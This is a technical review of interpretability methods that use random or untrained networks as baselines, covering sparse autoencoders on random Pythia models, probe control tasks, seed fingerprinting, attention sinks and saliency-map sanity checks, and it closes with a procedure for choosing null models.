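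They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9b. Each was a TopK SAE with 32 active latents per input and 64 latents per dimension of the stream, trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 random latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether passages were marked correctly (the fuzzing test). The score is the AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one (0.5 for guessing).

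In Pythia-6.9b, the scores of the trained model and the three random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality showed a broadly similar pattern, with the random models closer to the trained model than to the control. (One common metric, the share of the language model's performance that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, means nothing for a random model, because its predictions are bad either way.)

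The result didn't depend much on how the SAEs were set up. Training on a billion tokens gave similar results for two of the smaller models. On Pythia-1b, even an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time scored about as well as the standard ones, although it reconstructed the activations much worse. The auto-interpretability score is therefore a poor measure of how much of the activations an SAE has captured.

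The random models scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, and the gap to the trained model narrowed as the models grew. This may be partly because Pythia-70m has a width of 512, so its SAEs have only 32,768 latents, too few to give each of about 50,000 token types its own. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because on Pythia-160m the metrics stayed stable when the number of latents grew eightfold. Width itself may also matter, because single-token latents stand out more clearly from the noise in wider models.

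### What individual latents respond to

To measure how specific a latent is, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each token across its strongest examples and took the entropy of the resulting distribution. An entropy of zero means that all the activation falls on one token. They plot the average results as curves, but an appendix lists exact values for 16 latents from each version of Pythia-6.9b, two from every fourth layer. Averaging these separately for layers 0–12 and 16–28 gives:

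| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each value averages only eight latents, so small differences mean little. But the large difference in entropy agrees with the full curves, which rise with depth only for the trained model. In the deeper layers of this sample, the random models' latents score higher than the trained model's, because a latent that responds to a single token is easier to explain than one that responds to an idea.

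One step-0 latent at layer 28, for instance, responds to the token "old" and scores 0.97 with an explanation about age. Its examples include "44-year-old", but also "Bartholdy" and "Euromold", where "old" has nothing to do with age. Another latent, from the re-randomized model with trained embeddings, responds to the ampersand and scores a perfect 1.00.

Unlike the random models and the control, the trained model has some latents that combine high entropy with a good score. High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, since the control's latents have it too. In the sample, three trained latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.85. One responds to words about death and funerals, another to numbers used as identifiers, and the third to fragments of surnames. None of the 48 latents from random models has an entropy above 0.4. All 16 control latents exceed that entropy, but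 none scores above 0.57. Scatter plots of the larger sample show the same separation.

Some explanations in the appendix are wrong but still score well. For one latent in the re-randomized model, every listed example contains the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez". The explanation given is "polite expressions of gratitude", and it scores 0.95. It isn't clear why, but the judge must sometimes be able to recognize correct markings without a correct explanation.

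The method can also miss structure that isn't about words. For three of the four control latents at layers 20 and 28, all five listed examples come from the very start of a text window. These latents probably respond to position, which survives when the embeddings are random noise. Their explanations instead describe function words and punctuation, and their scores are at chance. The control has trained weights, so this isn't evidence about untrained models, but an SAE on a step-0 model could contain positional latents that the same pipeline would overlook.

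### How well the single-token prediction holds

The step-0 model is the cleanest test of the theory, and its entropy is low and flat with depth, as the theory predicts. But the prediction of exactly one token per latent is too strong. Only two of the 16 step-0 latents have entropy near zero. Most are around 0.1, which suggests one main token and a few weaker ones.

The TopK rule forces some token types to share latents. The single-token argument needs about one active latent per input, but these SAEs must use 32. If each of 50,000 token types always activated the same 32 latents, the 1.6 million pairings would be spread over 262,144 latents, or about six types per latent. In an untrained model, the types that share a latent should have nothing in common, and some of the explanations do read like random lists. One step-0 latent's explanation mentions "core", "climbing", "bot" and "filtration"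 and loosely links them through central parts, physical activities and artificial intelligence.

The re-randomized models are a less direct test because they keep the scale of the trained weights, so their attention may not be close to uniform. At Pythia-6.9b's width of 4,096 and a context of 2,048 tokens, attention starts to concentrate when the query and key weights have a standard deviation of about 0.022, and the entropy collapse threshold is about 0.031. Layers whose trained weights have a larger standard deviation than this would be outside the regime the single-token argument assumes.

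The scale of the weights seems to matter. Heap and colleagues found that the re-randomized models resemble the trained model more than the step-0 model does, especially in the total size of the latents' activations, and they suggest that weight norms are the reason. In their examples, the strongest activation of a layer-4 latent is 5.7 at step 0 and 22 in the re-randomized model. The entropy is low in both models, however, so either attention stays spread out at the trained scale, or each token keeps enough of its own vector in the residual stream for single-token latents to survive. Measuring the attention weights of the re-randomized models would distinguish between these explanations.

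### Do random layers preserve sparse structure or add it?

The single-token argument depends on random layers preserving sparse structure in the text. Heap and colleagues also tested whether random layers create sparse structure.

Multiplying an activation by a single random matrix preserves its sparse coefficients. If the activation is x = Dz plus a little noise, with feature directions D and sparse coefficients z, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz plus noise. The coefficients are still z, and the feature directions are now WD.

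An MLP is not linear, so they turned to simulations. In the simplest one, they compressed three sparse features into two dimensions, where the data form three arms, and passed the result through a random ReLU MLP. The arms remained, with fewer points between them, which suggests that the MLP sharpened the structure.

The larger simulation, in which a random MLP removed most of sparse data's advantage over Gaussian data, used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs recovered the true directions almost perfectly from the inputs when the sparsity penalty was well chosen. There is no list of true directions for an MLP's outputs, so the comparison with Gaussian data used explained variance at a given level of sparsity.

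They then tried real word vectors from GloVe, which learns each word's vector from the words that appear near it. These vectors were easier to encode sparsely than Gaussian data, but by a smaller margin than the artificial features. A random MLP again improved the results for both. This experiment used a single random seed, and none of the simulations included attention or a residual stream.

The simulations support both explanations, and which one matters more in a transformer may depend on the metric. Auto-interpretability scores require a link between activations and the text. Random layers can't create this link and can only preserve the one that consistent embeddings provide. When the control removes it, the scores drop to chance. Sparsity and reconstruction error don't depend on this link, so random MLPs could improve them on any input.

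The comparison between the random models also shows that an SAE can score well without learned embeddings. The step-0 model, which has random embeddings, scores about as well as the re-randomized model, which has trained ones. The embeddings don't have to encode anything about the meanings of words, as GloVe's and Pythia's do, as long as each token always starts from the same vector.

### A one-layer transformer with shuffled weights

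An earlier comparison is often cited as evidence that auto-interpretability scores do separate trained models from random ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. For the random version, they shuffled the entries within each trained weight matrix. This keeps each matrix's exact distribution of weights but destroys their arrangement, much as re-randomizing did in the Pythia models.

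The SAE on the shuffled model found many latents for single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other latents activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

Heap and colleagues describe this as a case in which the scores distinguished the two models well, but the details are less clear-cut. When Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote explanations of the latents and used them to predict activations, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Bricken and colleagues traced this to single-token latents, which were more common in the shuffled model and responded to their token even when only weakly active. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher,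 and the shuffled model's did about as badly as ordinary neurons.

The main SAE in the study had only 4,096 latents, far too few for a typical vocabulary, which would explain this split into two groups.

The trained model did better on two other tests. A human rater who didn't know where each latent came from preferred the trained model's latents. When Claude used an explanation to predict which output tokens a latent makes more likely, the median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model and 0.5, which is chance, for the shuffled one.

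The second of these tests has a known baseline. An SAE is trained on activations, without using the later weights that turn them into predictions. In a random model, those weights have no relation to what activates a latent, so a latent for "file" is as likely to promote "banana" as "folder". Structure in the inputs cannot change this, so sensible effects on the output are much better evidence of learning than a description of when a latent is active. The human rating is partly the same test, because its rubric also gives points for sensible effects on the output.

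### Board games

Board games provide a clearer case of trained models doing better. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on transformers that model game transcripts. According to Heap and colleagues, the SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better with a trained transformer than with random weights.

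Their explanation is that language and chess are sparse in different ways. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a specific meaning, so a latent that detects the word also detects a concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare, and no single token stands for it.

The property being tested may matter as much as the kind of data. Whether there is a knight on a particular square depends on the whole sequence of moves, including any later capture. An untrained transformer with nearly uniform attention preserves the latest move well, but it doesn't compute the board position. A language test for a property that depends as much on word order, such as who did what to whom, should also separate trained from random models. Auto-interpretability has no such predefined target, because it tests explanations of whatever the latent happens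 to respond to.

### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE and kept the transformer trained, so their results reveal nothing about what an untrained transformer contains.

The three baselines restrict how the sparse autoencoder is trained. The frozen decoder keeps the dictionary directions at their random starting values, and the frozen encoder does the same for the weights that determine when each latent is active. The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

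The headline comparison is 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for full SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there. These figures don't all come from the same baseline, as the results for one SAE type at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

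| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the full SAE on everything. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest, but it is much less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen feature at right angles to that direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a truly random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent can be useful with a much looser match.

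The interpretability result also needs care, because the score depends on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it can still learn with either kind of frozen decoder. When the encoder itself stayed random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. That is surprisingly high for random directions, but much weaker than the result of 0.87 against 0.90.

Good evidence supports the study's broader warning that an SAE can reconstruct a transformer's activations well without finding the features that produced them, whether or not the transformer is trained. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which was used on Pythia, recovered 43%.

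Nobody seems to have combined the two tests by training an SAE with a frozen encoder on a step-0 transformer. The theory predicts that the strongest examples of many latents would still come from one or a few tokens, because random units behave this way too.

### Probes on untrained encoders

Researchers found the same problem with probes several years before SAEs became popular. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, trained probes on the outputs of LSTMs, a type of network common before transformers. Probes on frozen random LSTMs did strikingly well on syntactic tasks such as labelling parts of speech, but no longer did so when trained on less data.

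Word memorization can explain both findings. A probe on random features can learn which words in its training data are usually nouns, but it can't apply this to new words. With fewer labelled training sentences, more of the test words are new.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a control task, every word type gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

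The ridge-probe formula from the previous section suggests that an untrained transformer with random embeddings should have a selectivity close to zero for a property that depends only on the token, provided the real and random-label tasks have the same mix of labels. In that section's example, the probe moved 98% of the way to the correct answer after ten examples of each token type. The formula doesn't contain the labels, so this figure is the same for parts of speech and for random labels. A probe with high accuracy and no selectivity would have found token identity, which is already there before training.

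Control tasks and random encoders complement each other. A control task shows how much a probe can memorize from the activations, but a selective probe could still be using a pattern that the architecture provides, such as position. Running the real task on a random encoder tests for this.

### Training only the embeddings

A transformer's random inner layers can also support computations that don't show up in its step-0 outputs. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze a transformer's inner layers at their random values and trained only the embedding and unembedding matrices. This was enough for the model to perform many algorithmic tasks, including modular arithmetic and checking whether parentheses are balanced.

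This does not contradict the picture of an untrained model that only averages its context and preserves token identity. That picture comes from signal propagation theory, which assumes that the weights are independent of the inputs, and training the embeddings breaks this assumption even though the layers stay random. The embeddings can line up with directions that the random query and key matrices happen to amplify, so that attention scores depend usefully on which tokens are present. The equations for random scores then no longer apply.

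Heap and colleagues point out that the Pythia model with trained embeddings and re-randomized layers is different. Its embeddings contain information about words, but they were trained with the original layers and not with the random weights that replaced them, so the theory's independence assumption still holds for this model.

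## Measuring how much initial structure survives training

A baseline from the untrained model matters most when the trained model still has some of the same structure. Training can keep a pattern that is present at step 0 or overwrite it. The pattern can also influence what the model learns and then disappear, so that the final weights depend on it even though nothing in the trained model resembles it. Measuring the model before and after training shows whether the pattern is still there, but finding out whether it influenced learning takes another training run with different starting conditions.

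How a pattern can survive training also depends on its origin. The causal mask and residual connections remain after training, so they can keep producing a positional pattern even if every weight has changed. A pattern that comes from the random draw of the initial weights can survive only if the trained weights retain some trace of those values.

### The positional profile of a trained model

Chowdhury compared an untrained and a pretrained Qwen2-0.5B on 200 sequences of 2,048 tokens from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. The influence profile was U-shaped in both, but pretraining made the U deeper, raising the ratio of the largest derivative to the smallest from about 100 to about 1,000. Two sizes of GPT-2 also kept their U-shape after pretraining.

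After pretraining, high influence extended from the last token across the final 10% to 15% of the sequence, and sharp peaks appeared elsewhere. In the test with joined 300-token excerpts, the pretrained model's peaks fell on the document boundaries, where the untrained profile is smooth, so the peaks must be learned. When Chowdhury trained a fresh copy for 100 steps, sharp peaks emerged within about 50 steps, while the middle of the profile sank further relative to the last token.

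Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the initial U-shape, but training may itself create part of the U-shape seen in trained models. Nearby words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one, so training encourages a model to favour recent tokens however it was initialized. Chowdhury argues that the middle positions receive weak gradients and therefore learn slowly. But a transformer uses the same weights at every position, and during training each token in the middle is also the last token for its own prediction.

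Herasimchyk and colleagues provide better evidence that the architecture still shapes the trained profile. Their predictions for the five ALiBi models used only the mask and the distance penalties in place of learned attention patterns, yet the Wasserstein distance from the measured profiles was only 0.02 to 0.15. The content-dependent part of learned attention therefore adds little to the average profile of these models. When they rescaled the outputs of attention layers in six models, their formula correctly predicted which way influence would shift in all 24 comparisons. But the predictions depend on mixing weights measured after training, so they don't show that the profile stayed the same from step 0.

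Chi and colleagues checked whether the 1/i variance law still holds after training. They trained a model without positional embeddings for 50,000 steps, or about 0.8 billion tokens. In the lowest layer, attention was still nearly even, and the variance of its output fell with position much as the theory predicts, but higher layers deviated from it.

They suggest that lower layers change less because they are further from the loss and receive smaller gradients, and because they handle simpler information that depends more on position. The first reason is doubtful for a pre-norm model, where gradients grow toward the input according to Alekseev's calculation. The law's survival also doesn't imply that the lowest layer's weights stayed close to their initial values, because any weights that keep attention nearly even would produce the same decay.

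### Recognizing a model's seed after training

Patterns that come from the random draw are a stricter test of survival, because the architecture can't recreate them. *Transformers Are Born Biased* introduces a test called SeedPrint for whether two models began from the same random weights:

1. Feed both models the same sequences of random Gaussian vectors and record the final vector for each sequence.
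2. Average each model's final vectors, list the dimensions with the highest averages, and keep the dimensions that are on both lists.
3. For each of these dimensions, rank the sequences by the value they produce in each model. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones).
4. Apply steps 2 and 3 to two tables of independent Gaussian noise, and test whether the models' correlations are higher than those from the noise. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a shared origin.

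The main experiment trained models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text. The data and their order were the same for every model, so only the initial weights differed. The table gives the ranges of p-values from the t-test version, for 12-layer LLaMA-style models and for a repeat with Qwen-style models.

| Comparison | LLaMA-style | Qwen-style |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models, different seeds | 0.36 to 0.68 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
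| Untrained and trained, different seeds | 0.035 to 0.43 | 0.026 to 0.29 |
| Untrained and trained, same seed | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The test classified every pair correctly, so the trained models retain some trace of their seeds, but that trace can be weak even when the p-value is tiny. In a related measurement with 10,000 random sequences and the 50 most biased dimensions, the paper describes the correlations as small, and their distribution overlapped with the one for a different seed. With 10,000 sequences, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of about 0.007 by chance. Averaging over 50 independent dimensions reduces this to about 0.001, so a mean correlation of just 0.005 would be five standard errors above zero.

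The p-values may also be somewhat too small. Three of the eight comparisons between an untrained model and a trained model with a different seed gave values below 0.05, although chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. This is possibly because the dimensions of a real network vary together, while those of the noise tables are independent. An error of this kind hardly matters for a p-value of 10⁻¹³, but it weakens the evidence for the LLaMA-style seed, whose p-value is 6 × 10⁻⁴.

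A cruder measure is the cosine similarity between all the initial parameters and all the trained ones, which the paper reports as 0.58 for two of the LLaMA-style seeds. Some of this similarity doesn't depend on the seed, because the scale factors in the normalization layers normally start at 1 in every model. At width 768, these factors would make up roughly 30% of the initial parameter vector's squared length.

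The paper's conclusion that the initial token preference persists through training goes beyond the evidence. The shared direction contributes a constant to each dimension, and adding a constant to every value doesn't change their ranking. The correlations therefore show that the two models vary in slightly similar ways across random inputs, not that the trained model still favours the same token. The overlap between the two lists in step 2 would be a more direct measure of whether the shared direction survives. The inputs are also random vectors rather than text, so a detectable trace may not affect the model's behaviour in normal use.

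In tests on larger models, SeedPrint linked five fine-tuned models to LLaMA-2-7B, with p-values from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for a mathematics model to 0.002 for CodeLlama, which had 500 billion tokens of further training. But these comparisons started from the pretrained LLaMA-2-7B, not its random initialization. They show that traces of the pretrained model survive fine-tuning, but those traces could all have been learned during pretraining. The paper's experiments with continued training on children's stories and computer code have the same limitation.

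The seed can still affect behaviour. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that a text can be traced to the model that wrote it even among models trained on exactly the same data, and that differences as small as the random seed can be enough. This doesn't require any initial structure to survive, because two models that start from different weights can learn different solutions, and the differences in their writing may come entirely from what they learned.

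### How perturbations grow through Pythia's layers

Training overwrote an initial pattern in the higher layers that Chi and colleagues studied. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives a clearer example. Farid measured how strongly layers amplify small changes to their input at eleven public checkpoints of Pythia-70M and six of Pythia-160M, from initialization to the end of training.

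For each block, Farid calculated the largest factor by which a small change to the residual stream can grow, divided it by the growth of the stream itself, and took the logarithm. The result is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, a standard measure of sensitivity in chaos theory. An exponent of 0.75 corresponds to a factor of 2.1, and an exponent of 2.32 to a factor of 10.

Farid also measured the largest growth across the whole stack of blocks and divided its logarithm by the number of blocks. This value can be much lower than the single-block exponents suggest, because the direction one block stretches most may differ from the direction the next one does. A coherence score measures how well these directions line up, with 1 for perfect alignment.

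| Measurement | 70M, step 0 | 70M, final | 160M, step 0 | 160M, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of one block | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per block | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

At step 0, both models had nearly the same profile: exponents fell from about 1.2 in the first block to 0.5 or less in the last. This fits an untrained pre-norm model, in which each block changes the stream proportionally less than the one before. Training then raised the exponents of all blocks, although the exponent of Pythia-70M's deepest block first fell from 0.53 to 0.22 by step 128. The average exponent was still rising at the last checkpoint.

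The exponent of the whole stack settled much earlier. In Pythia-70M, it stayed between 1.11 and 1.18 from step 4,000 onwards, less than 3% of the way through training. The individual blocks had become far more sensitive and their directions less aligned, and these changes partly cancelled, so the exponent alone could give the impression that the initial dynamics had largely survived. If the final model's blocks were perfectly aligned, the stack could amplify a small change by a factor on the order of 100 million, but the actual factor is below 2,000.

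The per-block average also makes the change in the whole stack look smaller than it is. Over six blocks, a rise from 0.87 to 1.1 increases the largest possible amplification from about 180 to over 700. Some of this increase may reflect growth in the length of the residual stream vector, which Farid corrected for only in the single-block exponents.

These results come from two small models, eight prompts and contexts of 16 tokens, so they may not carry over to larger models or longer texts. Farid also compared token alignment in random and trained versions of GPT-2, using a score that is 1 when all token vectors are parallel. With random weights, the token vectors became more aligned with depth, as a simplified model of attention predicts. In the trained model, the score stayed high, near 0.8, through all twelve blocks, without the gradual increase predicted for an untrained model.

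### Does initial variance cause attention sinks?

A pattern can matter for training even if it doesn't last. For example, Cowsik and colleagues predict test loss from two initial exponents, and their prediction doesn't require those exponents to keep their values. The most specific proposal of this kind concerns attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the sequence, that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning.

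Untrained models with nearly uniform attention don't have sinks. *Transformers Are Born Biased* counts a head as a sink head if the first token receives more than 25% of its attention on average. With uniform causal attention, the first token gets about 13% in a 32-token sequence and 1.3% in a 512-token one. In models with the Pythia-410M architecture, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that attention to the first token rose sharply during training, mainly in the middle and later layers.

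*Transformers Are Born Biased* proposes that the initial variance decay leads training towards sinks. Training could come to use the first token, whose attention output has the highest variance, as a stable reference point. To test the idea, the paper removes the decay by multiplying the attention output at position i by √i or by √(i/T), where T is the maximum context length of 2,048. After 200,000 training steps, 12-layer LLaMA-style models gave these results:

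| Attention output | Sink rate on WikiText-2 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | High at all lengths | 21.33 | 30.36 |
| Multiplied by √i | Lower | 21.95 | 28.70 |
| Multiplied by √(i/T) | Near zero | 21.02 | 30.48 |

Each change improved perplexity on one dataset and worsened it on the other, so neither was clearly worse overall. The differences are hard to interpret because there is only one value per model, with no spread across seeds. Perplexity may also miss some drawbacks. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that higher sink rates went with better performance on downstream tasks in billion-parameter models.

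The experiment shows that rescaling prevents sinks on the first token, but not that the initial variance causes them. The rescaling stays in place throughout training, so it changes the architecture as well as the starting conditions. The √(i/T) factor makes the first token's attention output 45 times smaller than usual at every step. Once a head has learned to attend to only a few tokens, its output no longer shrinks with position, so the rescaling creates a positional difference instead of removing one.

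The two versions equalize the initial variance to the same degree and differ only in overall scale, yet one nearly eliminated sinks and the other only reduced them. The size of the attention output relative to the residual stream must therefore matter too.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication, but two of its four authors also worked on the original paper. In a trained Llama-2-7B, preventing the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token turned it into a new sink. Amplifying the difference between its attention output and the average output had the same effect, but lengthening the whole output vector did not.

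Li and colleagues traced the effect to a few MLP neurons with unusually large weights, which respond strongly to the first token and write to a small number of dimensions. The next attention layer gives that token high scores. An untrained model has no such neurons, because all its hidden units have weights of about the same size. The neurons that use the variance difference to detect the first token therefore develop during training. That difference is available throughout training, so this mechanism could develop whether or not it was there at step 0.

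In separate pretraining runs, Li and colleagues suppressed sinks by normalizing the output of each attention head. This intervention is better matched than a fixed factor of √i because it adjusts as attention patterns change, but like the fixed factor, it stays in place throughout training.

Other accounts explain sinks by their function. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when its output isn't needed. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that sinks must form in certain tasks where the model should act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing. In its experiments, small models with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, formed no sinks. The paper also notes that discouraging attention to the first token may produce an equivalent sink elsewhere. The sink rate in *Transformers Are Born Biased*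 counts only attention to the first token, so it would miss such a sink.

The need for a harmless place to put attention could explain why sinks form, and the variance difference could explain why they form on the first token. But variance alone doesn't explain how strong they are. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that sinks became steadily more common as head size increased from 8 to 128, although the initial variance decay is the same at every head size. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) argues that no universal mechanism produces sinks, because they still occur in models that lack one or another component of the circuit it identifies in GPT-2.

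A more direct test would be to use the rescaling for only the first few thousand steps and then train normally. If sinks still did not form, the early variance difference would be one of their causes. If they formed later than usual but at full strength, the architecture and training objective would be enough to produce them without that difference.

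## Building an analytic baseline and judging a trained model against it

Researchers used random networks to check explanations of image classifiers several years before they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on random transformers. Their arguments about what comparing a trained network with a random one proves also apply to transformers.

### The randomization test for saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class changes when each pixel changes slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, but guided backpropagation gives much cleaner pictures by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back from the output to the image.

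Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, calculated what guided backpropagation and the plain gradient produce for a convolutional network with random weights. Guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class score it starts from, so a sharp outline of a cat is no evidence that a network has learned to recognize cats. The random filters that respond to a patch of the image point, on average, towards that patch. Guided backpropagation adds these filters with only positive weights, which rebuilds the patch. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough for a close match. The plain gradient adds the same filters with random signs, which produces noise.

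In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned the comparison into a general test. They computed a saliency map for a trained network, replaced its weights with random ones layer by layer from the output down, and measured how similar the map remained to the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

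Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which locates important regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared methods like this to an edge detector, which draws plausible outlines without using a model.

### The critics' replies

One method, integrated gradients, multiplies each pixel by an average gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. After randomization, its maps still looked similar to the originals and their absolute values had a high rank correlation, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero.

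The same group had already reported the high correlation in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the correlation to two choices in the analysis: ignoring signs and including black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST handwritten digit and get a value of exactly zero from any network.

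When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. To interpret that number, they multiplied the digits by unrelated random vectors and found a correlation of 0.424 between the results. Two maps that share only the input image therefore correlate at about 0.4, so the remaining similarity was not evidence that the method ignored the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. If a photograph contains one centred object, a correct map highlights it, but a random network's map may too. They made the task harder by joining two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuning a network to name only the object from one group. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both halves. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the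 test. They concluded that a carefully designed test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't separate good methods from bad ones.

The test is also a poor way to rank explanation methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that a method that outputs pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, because two samples of noise don't resemble each other. Randomizing a layer can also change a network less than expected. When they randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, its class scores stayed correlated with the original ones, so an accurate explanation should also stay similar. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has any effect on an explanation.

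*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes: averaging over many samples to reduce noise, and measuring how much an explanation's complexity increases after randomization instead of how similar the explanation stays. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the outcome can also depend on how researchers draw the random weights.

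The objections from Binder and colleagues and from Yona and Greenfeld concern the similarity measure, the choice of inputs and what counts as passing, not the basic idea that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. Anyone building a baseline for a transformer has to decide on the same three things.

### The procedure

1. Express the claim as a number. "Layer 8 groups tokens by topic" is too vague to compare with anything. "At layer 8, tokens from the same article have a cosine similarity 0.2 higher than tokens from different articles" is specific enough. Fix the layer, the inputs and the scaling before looking at the trained model.
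2. Decide what the null model must share with the trained one. It nearly always needs the same architecture and data. It also needs the trained embeddings if the claim is about what the layers add to them, and the trained weight norms if the claim is about how the weights are arranged and not how large they are.
3. Compute the expected value from the configuration file and the measured starting similarity of the inputs.
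4. Build the random model with several seeds and measure the spread. Five seeds give a standard deviation that is itself uncertain by about 35%. With 19 seeds, a trained value above all of them would occur by chance one time in twenty.
5. Check that the calculated value agrees with the average over seeds. If it doesn't, find the wrong assumption or use the simulated value.
6. Measure the trained model on the same inputs. Report the difference both in its original units and relative to the spread, since a tiny difference can be many standard deviations if the seeds agree closely.
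7. Confirm that the measurement can detect something the model is known to have learned. The joined photographs of Yona and Greenfeld are a check of this kind, because the right answer is known in advance.

The last step, testing the metric on a known learned feature, matters most when the trained model matches the baseline. Heap and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores barely differ between trained and random Pythia models, although the trained models have learned a great deal. The match shows that the score is insensitive to learning. Without that test, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had learned little.

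### Choosing a null model

| Null model | What it keeps | What a clear difference from it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Architecture, initial weight scale, average similarity of the inputs | Training changed the value, or an assumption is wrong |
| Step-0 checkpoint | Architecture, data, the model's own random draw | Training changed the value |
| Re-randomized weights with trained norms | Architecture, data, the learned size of each matrix | The arrangement of the trained weights matters, not only their size |
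| Gaussian inputs | The trained weights | The value depends on each token having a consistent vector |
| Shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs, training procedure | The value depends on the true relation between inputs and labels |
| Randomized autoencoder | The trained transformer | Training the autoencoder fully made a difference |

Only the first three replace the transformer's trained weights with random ones. Gaussian inputs keep the trained weights, so that comparison can help find a metric's floor but can't show that anything was learned. The randomized autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues also leave the transformer unchanged and test the tool researchers use to examine it.

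Shuffled labels are the only null that includes training, so they take a lot of compute but are also unusually informative. A network trained on random labels has memorized its data and has large, organized weights, so a trained model's difference from it can't come merely from an optimizer having changed the weights. A language model predicts its own text and has no separate labels to shuffle, so the nearest equivalent would be to train the same architecture on text with the words in random order, which keeps word frequencies but removes grammar. For a probe, the control tasks described earlier serve the same purpose with much less compute.

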